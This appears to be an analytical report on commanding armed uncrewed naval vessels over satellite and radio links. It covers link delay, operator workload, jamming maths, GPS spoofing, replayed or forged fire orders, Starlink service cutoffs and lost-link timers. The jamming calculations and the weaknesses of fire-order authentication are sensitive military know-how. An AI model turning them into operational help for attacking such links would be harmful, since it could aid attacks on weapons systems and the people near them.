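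If the boat holds a straight course, software can cancel this error entirely by aiming ahead of the boat. If the boat turns with a sideways acceleration a, a straight-line prediction over a time t misses by about ½at². The table assumes an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, which is a fairly hard turn for a small boat.

| Round-trip delay | Boat travels | Miss after straight-line prediction |
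|---|---|---|
| 0.046 s (Starlink median in the fjord) | 0.9 m | Under 1 cm |
| 0.48 s (geostationary minimum) | 9.6 m | 0.3 m |
| 1.376 s (slowest 1 per cent on one 5G service) | 28 m | 2.8 m |
| 2 s (pessimistic satellite case) | 40 m | 6 m |

The first three rows cover the network alone. A camera, a video encoder and a display add their own delay, often more than a good low-orbit link does. The rounds' flight time adds to the total, and because the error grows with the square of the total time, the delays together cause a larger error than the sum of their separate errors. If the rounds take 1.5 seconds to arrive, a gun aimed aboard the ship misses the turning boat by 3.4 metres. Aiming over the 2-second link increases the miss to 18 metres.

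The operator needs compressed video in this loop rather than full images, because sending a 200-kilobyte picture for each correction would take 1.6 seconds at 1 megabit a second. At 2.4 kilobits a second, the boat would travel 13 km before one picture arrived.

Experiments on remote control suggest that people start to struggle at delays well below 2 seconds. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten volunteers steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, with commands delayed by 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. Between 200 and 300 milliseconds, the volunteers slowed down and strayed further from the route by a statistically significant margin. Electrical recordings from the scalp changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in ways that the researchers interpret as heavier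 mental workload. They propose 400 milliseconds as a maximum for design because neither the recordings nor the driving differed significantly between 400 and 500. That reasoning is shaky because an experiment with ten people can easily miss a real difference.

Thirtyacre's experiment is closer to combat. He had 29 qualified fighter pilots fly 348 virtual-reality dogfights against a computer opponent. Round-trip delays ranged from 0 to 1.25 seconds, in an order designed to cancel out practice effects. Scores ranged from −1 for being directly in front of the opponent to 1 for being directly behind and pointing at it. A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and the pilots often didn't notice it. At 1.25 seconds, the mean score dropped by 0.41 in fights that began at high speed and 0.47 in those that began at low speed. In earlier trials with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots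 often flew into the ground.

The pilots could still get behind the opponent at the longest delay, but Thirtyacre had deliberately given them a better aircraft. He warns that the drop in score is the more reliable result, and that it would probably mean defeat between equal aircraft. Technique also mattered, since one pilot averaged 0.67 with a delay of 1.25 seconds.

Delay can make remote control less stable even without a human operator. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) used fixed software instead of a human to keep a simulated car in its lane, with 30 runs at each of six levels of delay. The car wandered more as the video delay increased, and delaying the commands as well made it worse. The car's instability grew at an accelerating rate as the delay increased. Any controller that responds to an error it saw some time ago will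 tend to overcorrect, however quickly it reacts.

Operators can tolerate much longer delays when the task is slow. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), three operators used a robot to steer a guidewire, the thin wire that doctors thread through blood vessels. They reached the target in 53 of 54 attempts, and the one failure was a robot malfunction. In the worst condition, commands took a median of 392 milliseconds to arrive and video took 522, so the round trip took nearly a second. The operators were no slower than with the robot beside them, probably because a guidewire stays where it is when the operator pauses. There were too few attempts to rule out small effects.

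Aiming at a fast boat is much more like the dogfight task than the guidewire task, so the satellite's height matters here. A geostationary link has a round trip of at least 0.48 seconds, which is longer than the delay at which Chen's volunteers got worse, though the pilots in high-speed fights showed no significant loss at 0.5 seconds. In good conditions, low-orbit links have delays well below both figures.

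Most of the difficulty disappears if the equipment aims the gun instead of the operator. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Killer Robots*, the US Army's remote gun mount, known as CROWS, already has a stabilised platform, a thermal camera, a laser rangefinder and fire-control software. Its operator normally sits inside the same vehicle, so its use doesn't show how well it would work over a long link, but the same equipment on a USV could keep the gun aimed at a boat that the operator has selected. The Dahlgren boat of 2019 calculated its aim this way. The operator would then only have to approve the target, and a 2-second delay would add little to a decision that takes 20 seconds.

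Stopping the gun remains a problem. If the people on the boat raise their hands, the operator sees it one second later, and the order to stop takes another second to arrive. Even if the operator reacts instantly, a machine gun that fires 8 rounds a second will have fired 16 more. Short bursts would reduce that number but also lower the chance of hitting.

### A missile coming at the ship

Defence against a sea-skimming missile allows the least time of any engagement. A ship's radar 16 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 2 metres when it is about 22 km away, according to the radio horizon formula. At 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, the missile arrives about 74 seconds later.

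The ship cannot use all of that. This example assumes that it needs 10 seconds to build a track, perhaps from four radar readings 2.5 seconds apart, and that its interceptor averages 600 metres a second and has to hit the attacker at least 3 km away. The attacker reaches that point 64 seconds after detection and the interceptor takes 5 seconds to get there, so the ship must launch within 59 seconds of detection. If confirming a miss takes 5 seconds, the ship has to launch its first interceptor within about 44 seconds of detection to leave time for a second.

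The operator's decision time is the weakest assumption in this calculation. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, gave 32 people 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event on a simulated ship, and the participants performed worse with the shorter time. The events did not involve weapons, but 20 and 60 seconds are reasonable figures for a hurried decision and a less hurried one. The table assumes that the operator is already at the screen and, unless stated otherwise, does not refer the decision to anyone else.

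| Evidence and link | Human time | Order arrives after detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track, narrowband at 2.4 kilobits/s | 20 s | 31.5 s | Time for two attempts |
| Track, geostationary at 1 megabit/s | 20 s | 30.5 s | Time for two attempts |
| Track, low orbit at 1 megabit/s | 20 s | 30.0 s | Time for two attempts |
| Image, geostationary at 1 megabit/s | 20 s | 32.1 s | Time for two attempts |
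| Image, geostationary at 1 megabit/s | 20 s, then 30 s of referral | 62.1 s | Too late |
| Image, geostationary at 1 megabit/s | 60 s | 72.1 s | Too late |
| Image, narrowband at 2.4 kilobits/s | 20 s | 698 s | The missile hit 10 minutes earlier |

A track message is about 100 bytes, which even the slowest narrowband channel delivers in a third of a second. If the operator decides from that message alone, the worst link in the table takes only 1.5 seconds longer than the best. If the operator thinks for an extra 40 seconds, or makes one telephone call to an admiral, the ship loses its chance to engage. The choice of satellite link makes a large difference only if the operator insists on a picture over a narrowband channel. A picture might add little, because a camera is unlikely to show much of a small missile 22 km away, and the target's speed and height already suggest a missile, since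 very few other things fly at 300 metres a second just above the waves.

An alert operator who holds the authority and accepts the software's track could therefore approve this shot over an ordinary satellite link. But with 20 seconds and only the track to judge by, the operator could easily approve by reflex.

A faster missile leaves very little margin. At 900 metres a second, it arrives in under 25 seconds, and the last useful launch is at about 16 seconds. After 10 seconds of tracking, roughly 6 remain for the link and the human together. A geostationary round trip would take about 8 per cent of that, which is no longer trivial, but even a low-orbit satellite would not leave anyone time to think. An officer beside the radar on a crewed ship would also have about 6 seconds, so in this case the missile's speed is a stronger reason for automatic fire than the link is.

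### One operator, several ships

So far, each operator has had one ship and no other tasks. Navies hope that a few people will supervise many USVs, which would increase both the load on the link and the operators' mental workload.

Researchers estimate how many vehicles one person can manage with a measure called fan-out, which *FleetScape* (2026) describes as a calculation from activity time and interaction time. In its simplest form, fan-out is the time a vehicle can work acceptably on its own divided by the time the operator must spend on it. For example, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a proposal for merchant shipping, the "six-ships concept", in which one operator inspects each of six vessels for about 10 minutes every hour in quiet open water. These inspections fill the hour and leave no time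 for an emergency. The review adds that operators struggle to monitor even one uncrewed ship effectively with current displays.

A slow link reduces the fan-out further. If the operator waits 11 minutes for a picture during each inspection, the interaction time rises to 21 minutes and the fan-out falls below three. The operator could work on another ship while the picture loads, but would have to remember the situation on each ship.

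Veitch and colleagues tested this sort of supervision directly. Their participants, a mixture of gamers and trained navigators, watched either one vessel or three and then had to step in. They did worse with three vessels than with one, and worse without decision-support software. Half an hour of uneventful watching bored them more than five minutes did, but affected their performance only slightly. Neither group did better overall. The decline from one vessel to three is more worrying because navies have much larger increases in mind.

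In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) examined larger numbers in a simpler task. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, one of which disappeared, and asked which colour it had been. Adding or removing two drones between clips hardly affected accuracy, although people continued to report a heavier workload after a small reduction. When the number rose by eight, accuracy fell, and some participants described panic. The participants were online volunteers, and software could easily report a missing drone. But an operator would face a similar jump if eight ships came under attack after a quiet period, and would have much more to work out about each one.

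*Immersive A/B testing* (2026), from the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN, describes the only one of these tests to involve both naval professionals and missile-carrying USVs. In a two-day simulation, 12 professionals ran a future frigate accompanied by four uncrewed missile carriers, and had to deal with a suspicious vessel and an engine fault on one USV. A team of six, spread over four places and with a technical analyst ashore, had a lower workload and performed better than a team of four in two places. MARIN calls the results preliminary. The teams differed in size, location and specialist support, so the test can't show which of these helped, and the account mentions no missile launches. The results do suggest that uncrewed ships still need people elsewhere.

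Counts of "one operator" can also leave out most of the team. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team in a DARPA programme that field-tested swarms of small ground and air robots. The team ended up with five separate human roles. A commander set the objectives without directly controlling the swarm, an operator ran it, and others looked after the robots' health and the work on the ground.

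Averages such as fan-out are a poor guide to combat because every ship needs a decision at the same time during an attack. The table shows when the last decision is made, ignoring propagation delay, if several USVs share one link, each sends one 200-kilobyte image, and each decision takes 20 seconds.

| Ships asking at once | 2.4 kilobits/s, one operator | 1 megabit/s, one operator | 1 megabit/s, one operator per ship |
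|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 minutes | 22 s | 22 s |
| 4 | 45 minutes | 82 s | 26 s |
| 12 | 2 hours 14 minutes | 4 minutes | 39 s |

With these assumptions, the bottleneck moves from the link to the operator at 80 kilobits a second, the rate at which one image takes 20 seconds to arrive. Above that rate, a navy gains more by adding operators than by buying bandwidth. In the missile example, one operator working from tracks could approve interceptors for two ships under simultaneous attack. A third approval would arrive at about 71 seconds, 12 seconds too late for a useful launch.

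Continuous video loads the link even when nobody is making a decision. If each boat sends four camera streams of 2 megabits a second each, it needs 8 megabits a second, which is well within what Starlink provided in the Kiel Fjord. Twenty-four boats need 192 megabits a second. Even if each boat has its own terminal, terminals close together share the capacity of the same satellites.

During US Navy tests of uncrewed boats and flying drones in California in April 2025, Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection because controlling several systems at once used so much data. Jeans (2026), in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, cites a Navy safety report, reviewed by Reuters, which concluded that relying on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". The report also faulted Silvus radios and a Viasat network system. More tests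 had intermittent connections that summer, before a global Starlink outage in August stopped two dozen boats.

This is the best public evidence that fleet size alone can strain a link, without enemy interference, but it is thin. Jeans doesn't give the number of vehicles, their data rates or how much the connection slowed, and neither the Navy nor SpaceX responded to his questions. So an outsider can't tell whether the satellites ran out of capacity or the boats were sending far more video than their operators needed. Jeans also doesn't mention any requests to fire, which an armed fleet would add to the same traffic, probably in bursts when several ships found targets together.

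## How can the link be jammed, cut off or overwhelmed?

No enemy caused the Starlink trouble in the Navy's April 2025 tests. In a war, an enemy would try to jam the link, deceive the ship about its position or break into the network. Rain, a software fault or a provider that withdraws its service can also end contact. The cause matters to a remote commander because some failures stop all communication, while others stop the pictures but let a short order to fire through.

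### Jamming on the way up and on the way down

A receiver has to pick the wanted signal out of background noise, and a jammer adds radio energy on the same frequencies until the receiver can no longer do so. Jamming acts only on the receiver, so a jammer right beside a ship blocks the pictures the ship sends only if the jammer's energy also reaches the antenna receiving them.

On a satellite link, the ship's pictures go up to the satellite and down to a ground station, and the order to fire takes the same route in reverse. An enemy can try to block the pictures by transmitting at the satellite, which receives signals from a wide area of land and sea. The jammer can be anywhere in that area, perhaps on land hundreds of kilometres from the ship, and may also block signals from other ships there.

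To jam the order on its way down to the ship, the enemy has to get a signal into the ship's own antenna. That normally requires a line of sight, so the radio horizon limits the jammer's range, and a jammer on an aircraft can work from much farther away than one on another vessel.

A jammer may therefore block one direction and leave the other open. Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, ranks this as the jammer's second-best result, after blocking both directions. The commander may then see a target but be unable to order the ship to attack or hold fire, or she may be able to order an attack without seeing the target.

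The usual measure of jamming is the jammer-to-signal ratio, J/S, which compares the two powers at the receiver:

J/S = (P_J × G_J × g_J × R_S²) ÷ (P_S × G_S × g_S × R_J²)

P is the transmitter's power and R is its distance from the receiver. The subscript J refers to the jammer and S to the wanted signal. G is the transmitting antenna's gain, which is how many times stronger the signal is in the receiver's direction than it would be from an antenna that radiates equally in all directions. Lowercase g is the receiving antenna's gain towards each transmitter. RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the effective radiated power required* gives the same relation with an extra term for losses.

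The distances are squared because radio energy spreads over a sphere, so a transmitter twice as far away delivers a quarter of the power. The formula assumes clear space and that all of the jammer's output falls inside the receiver's frequency band. A ratio of 1 is a rough dividing line, since some receivers fail well below it and others, with robust coding, keep working a little above it.

### A worked example

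This example uses invented values and describes no real system. A satellite 1,000 km from a ship transmits 10 watts through an antenna with a gain of 1,000. An aircraft 100 km from the ship carries a 100-watt jammer with a gain of 10. The ship has a simple antenna that hears equally well in all directions, so both values of g are 1:

J/S = (100 × 10 × 1 × 1,000²) ÷ (10 × 1,000 × 1 × 100²) = 10

The satellite's power times antenna gain is ten times the jammer's, but the jammer is so much closer that its signal is ten times stronger at the ship.

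If the ship instead uses a dish with a gain of 1,000 towards the satellite and 0.1 towards the aircraft near the horizon, the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) falls to 0.001. To match the satellite's signal at the receiver, the jammer would need 1,000 times the power or would have to come within about 3 km.

The uplink from ship to satellite has less margin against jamming than the downlink. Suppose the ship sends its pictures with 10 watts through an antenna with a gain of 1,000, and the enemy has a 100-watt jammer ashore with a dish of gain 10,000 pointed at the satellite. The ship and the jammer are about equally far from the satellite, so distance gives neither signal an advantage.

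| Signal under attack | Receiving antenna | J/S |
|---|---|---|
| Down to the ship | Ship's all-round antenna | 10 |
| Down to the ship | Ship's dish | 0.001 |
| Up to the satellite | Jammer and ship in the same satellite beam | 100 |
| Up to the satellite | Jammer outside the beam, where the satellite's gain is a thousandth as high | 0.1 |

With these values, the pictures are much easier to stop than the order. The order also has to go up to the satellite, from a ground station at the other end of the link, but that station can use a bigger dish and more power than a small ship, and it can sit far from the enemy.

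In Warrington's model of line-of-sight radio on land, received power falls with the fourth power of distance, because the reflection off the ground partly cancels the direct signal. In Warrington's example, a jammer 4 km from a receiver produces a signal there about twice as strong as that of a friendly radio 3 km away. If the two friendly radios move to within 2.5 km of each other, the wanted signal matches the jammer's, which engineers call burn-through. If the same model holds over a calm sea, a destroyer that halves its 25 km distance from a USV makes its signal there sixteen times stronger, but it also brings its crew closer to whatever the USV was sent to fight.

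### What makes jamming harder, and what it costs

The dish in the worked example improved the ratio ten-thousandfold just by receiving mainly from the right direction. Some antennas can also form a null, a direction from which they receive almost nothing, and steer it towards the jammer. But a narrow beam has to stay on the satellite while the ship rolls, and any pointing error loses some of the wanted signal.

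Raising the frequency narrows the beam without a bigger dish. The beam's width in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the dish's diameter, so a 1 m dish has a beam about 2 degrees wide at 10 gigahertz and 0.5 degrees at 40. Higher frequencies also offer more room for wideband signals, but rain absorbs and scatters short wavelengths much more than long ones. If a storm between ship and satellite cuts the wanted signal to a tenth and the jammer is in dry air nearby, the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) rises tenfold with no increase in the jammer's power.

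Spread-spectrum transmitters resist jamming by spreading each bit over a much wider band than it needs, in a pattern that only the two ends know, or by hopping between frequencies in a secret order. The receiver recombines the wanted signal, while the jammer's energy stays spread out. In the simplest case, the benefit equals the width of the band divided by the data rate.

With a band 24 megahertz wide and the J/S of 100 from the table, the benefit at 2.4 kilobits a second is 10,000. This brings the effective ratio down to 0.01, and the link works. At 1 megabit a second the benefit is only 24, and the jammer remains about four times too strong. Stronger protection therefore requires a lower data rate, which is fine for an order but leaves the commander waiting many minutes for a picture.

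As jamming gets worse, a well-designed link therefore stops carrying images long before it stops carrying orders. The commander can still fire for some time after she has lost most of her ability to judge the target.

Using many satellites makes a link harder to jam, because a jamming dish pointed at one satellite sends little energy to the others. *Distributed Uplink Anti-Jamming in LEO Mega-Constellations via Game-Theoretic Beamforming* (2026) simulates a ground terminal against a jammer with ten times its power, using the real orbits of Starlink satellites. The terminal and the jammer each choose among the nearest one, three or five satellites.

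The paper also analyzes a single satellite 550 km overhead, with four jamming dishes in a ring around the user. When the ring is wide, the satellite can form deep nulls on the jammers and the user loses almost nothing. When the ring is tight, a null on the jammers begins to cover the user too, so one satellite alone cannot always protect the link. These geometric calculations don't establish what Starlink's own satellites can do.

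This protection requires a very large constellation, which few organisations can afford. Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, and its customers all depend on one company's software and decisions.

### Interference with Starlink in Iran and Ukraine

Iran interfered with Starlink in January 2026, when the government shut down most of the internet during protests, though the severity of the disruption to Starlink is disputed. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, says that Starlink "cannot be jammed or blown up", according to Cybernews' *Here's how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine's defenses*, but the claim about jamming is wrong if taken literally.

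The best measurement comes from the diagnostic data of one Starlink terminal. bne IntelliNews' *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (2026) reports an analysis of that data, which the technology expert Nariman Gharib announced. The terminal was receiving 18 GPS satellites but had marked their signals as untrustworthy. That points to spoofing, in which a transmitter imitates navigation satellites to give a false position, because plain jamming would have left the terminal with few satellites or none. The terminal lost 20 to 22 per cent of its data packets over five minutes, against a normal loss of under 1 per cent, and its beam pointed 1 to 1.2 degrees off target. It recorded no stable connection in 24 minutes, though it did join the network and exchange control messages.

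*Starlink's Resilience Despite Interference While Iran Moves Toward a Sustainable Isolation* (2026), by the Iranian internet rights group Filterwatch, found losses of 10 to 40 per cent, depending on the hour and the neighbourhood, mostly in Tehran. Some areas had no interference, and Starlink as a whole kept working. Field reports suggested that the authorities were using mobile jammers.

Some reports give much higher figures. Amir Rashidi, an expert on the Iranian internet, said that the disruption rose from about 30 per cent to more than 80 per cent of traffic at one point, according to Firstpost. Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* traces the 80 per cent figure to anonymous reports from users in Rashidi's network of activists. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* gives "up to 80%" for the war between February and April 2026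 but does not identify who measured it.

Experts also disagree about the method. Rashidi thought the interference went beyond GPS. An analyst quoted by Supercluster thinks Iran probably attacked GPS, which terminals use to work out where the satellites are. Data from gpsjam.org, cited by The Washington Times (2026), do show more GPS interference around large Iranian cities. Gharib's terminal fits the GPS explanation, but Iran could easily have used both methods.

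For Ukraine, the public evidence on jamming is weaker, even though the war there has lasted much longer. heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* says that Russia has reportedly been able to disrupt Starlink extensively for about a year, but gives no figures. Two naval officers said the success rate of Ukraine's USV attacks fell sharply as Russia found countermeasures, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Drone Boats Fitted With Illicit Starlink Terminals*. Those countermeasures may include jamming, but guns, nets and patrols would also lower the success rate.

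| Source | Kind of evidence | What it reports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| bne IntelliNews | Measurement | 20 to 22 per cent of packets lost | One terminal, 24 minutes |
| Filterwatch | Monitoring and field reports | 10 to 40 per cent lost, service still working | Little detail on method |
| *Distributed Uplink Anti-Jamming in LEO Mega-Constellations via Game-Theoretic Beamforming* | Simulation | Limits to what one satellite can do against nearby jammers | No real terminal or jammer |
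| Rashidi, in Firstpost | Claim | Over 80 per cent of traffic disrupted at one point | Anonymous users |
| heise online | Claim | Extensive Russian disruption | No figures |
| Musk, in Cybernews | Claim | Nobody can jam Starlink | He sells it, and the Iranian data contradict him |

Even the disputed 80 per cent packet loss would not necessarily stop an order to fire. A 200-byte order fits in one packet. If the link loses 40 per cent of packets at random, sending five copies gives a 99 per cent chance that at least one arrives. At 80 per cent loss, the sender needs 21 copies for the same chance, which takes about 2 seconds at ten copies a second. Jamming tends to come in bursts, so real orders would sometimes take longer to arrive. The ship also has to recognise the copies as the same order, or it might fire more than once.

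Packet loss affects pictures much more than short messages. A 200-kilobyte image needs about 140 packets, and at 80 per cent loss the ship would have to send each one five times on average. Ordinary internet software adds to the delay by treating lost packets as a sign of congestion and slowing down. Filterwatch describes the same pattern in Iran, where civilians could eventually get short messages through a connection that was useless for video calls.

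### Bad weather, false positions and false orders

A small ship in heavy seas can lose its satellite link even with no enemy present. It rolls faster than a big ship, its antenna sits lower, and a mast or a wave may block the signal from a satellite near the horizon. Electronically steered antennas can correct their aim faster than a motorized dish, but a mast can still block their signal. These interruptions may last only seconds, but a few of them would be serious in the missile example, where the whole decision had to fit into 59 seconds.

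A ship that loses satellite navigation can also lose its communications link if the terminal depends on the same signals. Between 28 February and 30 April 2026, 1,100 vessels near the Strait of Hormuz had their satellite navigation disrupted by lost signals or false positions, according to The Space Review. An uncrewed ship that detects a lost signal can warn its operator and fall back on other instruments. A false position is more dangerous if the ship doesn't detect it, because the ship then has no reason to do either.

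A USV works out where a target is by adding the target's range and bearing to its own position. If an enemy has falsified that position by 5 km, every track the USV reports is wrong by 5 km, but its pictures look normal. Staff ashore who compare the track with other sources may then match it to the wrong vessel. The operator could correctly identify a ship in the picture, approve an attack on it, and send the missile to another ship's coordinates.

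Jamming can stop a USV from firing on command but cannot by itself make one fire. For that, an enemy has to get the ship to accept a false order. Encryption hides orders from eavesdroppers, and authentication lets the ship check that an order came from someone with the right key. An enemy could still record a genuine order and send it again the next day. Giving each order a unique number and a time limit helps prevent this. But the time limit depends on the ship's clock, which is often set by satellite navigation, so spoofing the navigation signal might make the ship accept an expired order if nothing else checks the time.

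An intruder inside the operator's own computer is harder to stop. Orders from that computer carry valid keys, so the ship has no basis for rejecting them. The intruder could instead alter the pictures the commander sees, so that the commander gives a genuine order based on false information. No account of the firings described earlier mentions an intrusion, though a navy that found one would have good reason to keep it secret.

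An enemy can also attack the shore end of the link with explosives. A satellite image published in The Space Review shows destroyed satellite communications terminals at the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain after Iranian strikes in 2026. An operator ashore from the same fleet made the firing decisions during Digital Talon in 2023. The effect of the strikes on the fleet's communications is unclear, and it may well have had other terminals. Still, putting the decision-maker ashore means that a navy has a fixed building to protect as well.

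### When the provider refuses service

According to Mint's *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*, SpaceX imposed geographical limits around Crimea in autumn 2022 that cut the connections of Ukraine's naval drones. This happened at about the time Ukrainian units were trying to expand their attacks on Russian naval bases there. The effect on an attacking boat was the same as successful jamming, but narrow beams and secret codes could not have prevented it.

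The restrictions of autumn 2026 involved Starshield, the military version of Starlink. On the night of 14 October, Ukrainian terminals began to lose contact above speeds that varied by unit from 72 to 161 km/h, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Mint reports that drones worth millions of dollars lost their connection and drifted until they crashed.

Ukraine bases its claim that someone deliberately restricted Starshield by speed partly on tests. Sega's *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна* reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky said specialists had driven terminals at 180 km/h inside the European Union without losing contact, and that on 24 October the defence ministry declared the link stable above 400 km/h again. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine seeks explanation on Starshield speed restrictions from US* reports that in November the ministry recorded a new limit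 of 161 km/h over occupied territory and none over territory that Ukraine controls.

The limit follows the front line, so it seems unlikely to be a glitch. SpaceX told Axios that there had been "no change". Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, reports that the company blamed a technical issue, while two Ukrainian soldiers said the limits were still in place. The Ukrainian measurements come from an interested party, but soldiers in several units describe the same thing.

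Reports differ on who gave the order. Engadget's *Zelenskyy says Starshield has been slowed again, endangering Ukraine's defense* contrasts a Reuters report that the October order came from inside the White House with a Wall Street Journal report that Musk gave it himself. Musk first said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and later wrote that a "loophole" in Ukraine's use of Starlink had been closed. A US government source told Mint that the decision had bypassed the Department of War.

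The harm is also hard to measure. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, estimated that Ukraine's interception rate against Russian jet-powered drones fell from 77 per cent to about 74 per cent during the October limits. A change of three points in ten days could easily be chance. Losses may also have been larger than the average in places where only a fast interceptor would work.

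A limit of 161 km/h would not affect most boats. A fast USV can reach the lowest threshold, 72 km/h (about 39 knots), at full speed, so it might keep its link until its final sprint. Any drone or missile that relied on its own terminal after launch would be more exposed to these limits.

A provider's refusal of service can hurt Russia too. In early 2026, SpaceX began to block unregistered Starlink terminals in the war zone at Ukraine's request. Kurir's *GDE SU NESTALE STOTINE RUSKIH POMORSKIH DRONOVA* quotes Denis Kanin, head of Ukraine's association of sea-drone makers and experts, as saying that Russia had prepared 300 to 600 naval drones for the year. He thinks losing Starlink was a key reason Russia used so few of them, though he also credits Ukraine's defences. His figures are estimates of an enemy's fleet. The block was incomplete, since in June a Ukrainian adviser reported Russian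 attack boats with illicit Starlink terminals near Odesa.

The US Navy is in a stronger position than Ukraine because it is a large customer of SpaceX, its government regulates the company, and some Starshield equipment for American forces runs on separate hardware. Still, in 2024 Congressman Mike Gallagher wrote to Musk about concerns that SpaceX was withholding service from American troops in Taiwan. SpaceX disputed the claim. An allied navy that rents the same service has less protection, and Mint reports that foreign militaries are reconsidering their contracts.

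### Transmitting gives the ship away

When a ship sends pictures, an enemy can detect its radio signal without decoding it. A receiver with a directional antenna gives a bearing to the ship, and a bearing from a second receiver elsewhere crosses the first at the ship's position. If each bearing is accurate to 2 degrees and the ship is 50 km from each receiver, the error across each line is about 1.7 km. That is too rough to aim most weapons, but good enough to send an aircraft to look.

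How easily an enemy can detect a link depends largely on where the transmitter sends its energy. If a radio transmits to a destroyer in all directions, any suitable receiver within its horizon can pick up the signal. A dish pointed at a satellite sends most of its energy upwards, so a listener at sea level can receive only the small amount that leaks out sideways. Spread-spectrum signals are also harder to pick out of the noise. Both measures also give some protection against jamming.

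A ship is also easier to detect the longer it transmits. Even on the slowest channel, sending a track takes so little time that a listener briefly monitoring the wrong frequency could miss it. Sending an image on that channel takes minutes, and live video keeps the ship transmitting continuously.

Navies respond with emission control, which means restricting when a ship may transmit. Receiving gives off almost no energy, so a silent USV can still get orders and intelligence from a satellite broadcast, but it cannot send the commander a picture of its target or acknowledge an order. Transmitting also reveals a crewed warship, but its captain can look at a target and decide to fire with the radios off. A USV that needs approval for each shot has to transmit once it has found an enemy, perhaps when the enemy is close enough to detect the signal.

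### The August 2025 outage and the trouble with averages

In the clearest public case of the US Navy losing contact with a group of uncrewed vessels, the cause was a Starlink outage, not an enemy. The outage, in August 2025, left two dozen vessels drifting off California and halted a Navy test for almost an hour, according to Jeans's report for Reuters, which drew on internal Navy documents. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026) reprints the report, which describes the outage as global. heise online dates it to 18 August and says that it affected parts of North America. On either account, every boat relied on Starlink, so a single outage could cut them all off.

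Intermittent Starlink problems had disrupted another series of Navy tests in the weeks before. The causes are not clear from the documents, but could have been the satellites, the boats' terminals or the amount of traffic. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the test, though its chief information officer said the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems" for its network.

Boats also stopped that summer for reasons other than a lost link. Reuters reported that in a July test off California, one vessel stalled and another ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. A stopped boat is therefore poor evidence that the link failed, unless somebody has checked the link itself.

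Ukraine had a worse outage in July 2025. A software fault took Starlink down along the entire front from 22:41 until about 01:05, and a drone commander said his side had postponed several combat operations, as Mediafax's *Pana globală Starlink a afectat comunicațiile militare ale Ucrainei* reports from Reuters. Having thousands of satellites protects the link well against a jammer that can aim at only a few of them, but very little against a fault in software they all share.

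Neither outage would look alarming in an annual average. Together they lasted about 3.4 hours, so a user who lost the link only during those two outages would have had it for 99.96 per cent of the year.

Engineers usually measure a link's reliability by its availability, the share of time it works. A link with 99.5 per cent availability is down for about 44 hours a year. If those hours fall at random, a commander who needs to approve a shot has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the link down, a risk many navies would accept.

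An enemy can choose when to jam the link. Suppose it attacks a USV ten times in a year, for ten minutes each time, and jams the link throughout every attack. The link is then down for 100 minutes, so its availability for the year is 99.98 per cent. That is higher than the first link's availability, yet the link failed every time the commander needed it. The enemy could instead cause all 44 hours of downtime in the first two days of a war.

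Average availability also overstates the reliability of a fleet with two links. If each works 99.5 per cent of the time and they fail independently, both are down at the same time for only about 13 minutes a year, but one jammer or one false navigation signal may disable both. A more useful figure would be the chance that an order arrives in time while an enemy is trying to stop it. Navies may well have such figures but have good reason not to publish them.

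Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, thinks Starlink is worth the risk of an outage during an operation. The service is cheap, and he told Reuters that being able to use it almost everywhere makes up for its vulnerabilities.

He is probably right about accidental outages. An hour-long failure at a random time in the year has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of covering any particular moment, and the older alternative may be a much slower narrowband channel. Losing an hour now and then is acceptable for scouting, moving ships around and reporting tracks. His argument is weaker for an order to fire, because the benefit of reach is averaged over the whole year and the whole ocean, while the order has to get through at one time and place that the enemy may have picked.

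## What should the ship and its weapons do when the link drops?

When no message can get through, an uncrewed ship has only the instructions it already carries. Its owners therefore have to decide before it sails where it will go if the link drops and, separately, what its weapons may do. For example, a rule that sends the ship home after an hour of silence does not settle whether it may still launch a missile if a commander approved the launch just before the silence began.

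### Detecting a lost link

Ships usually detect a lost link with a heartbeat, a short check message that the control station sends at fixed intervals. Each valid message restarts a timer aboard the ship, and if the timer runs out, the ship treats the link as lost. The European Defence Agency's *Best Practice Guide for Unmanned Maritime Systems Handling, Operations, Design and Regulations* (2022), a non-binding document by several governments and companies, recommends that the vessel then move to a predetermined safe state. It also recommends an adjustable timer, since a short silence may be harmless. It stresses that the vessel itself must detect the loss, because an operator who notices it can do almost nothing.

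A short timer reacts quickly but produces false alarms on a poor link. Suppose the station sends one check message a second, each message is lost with probability p, and the timer runs out after n misses in a row. A false alarm then occurs on average every 1 ÷ ((1 − p) × pⁿ) seconds.

| Timer | 1 per cent of messages lost | 40 per cent lost | 80 per cent lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | Every 12 days | Every 26 s | Every 10 s |
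| 10 s | Practically never | Every 4.4 hours | Every 47 s |
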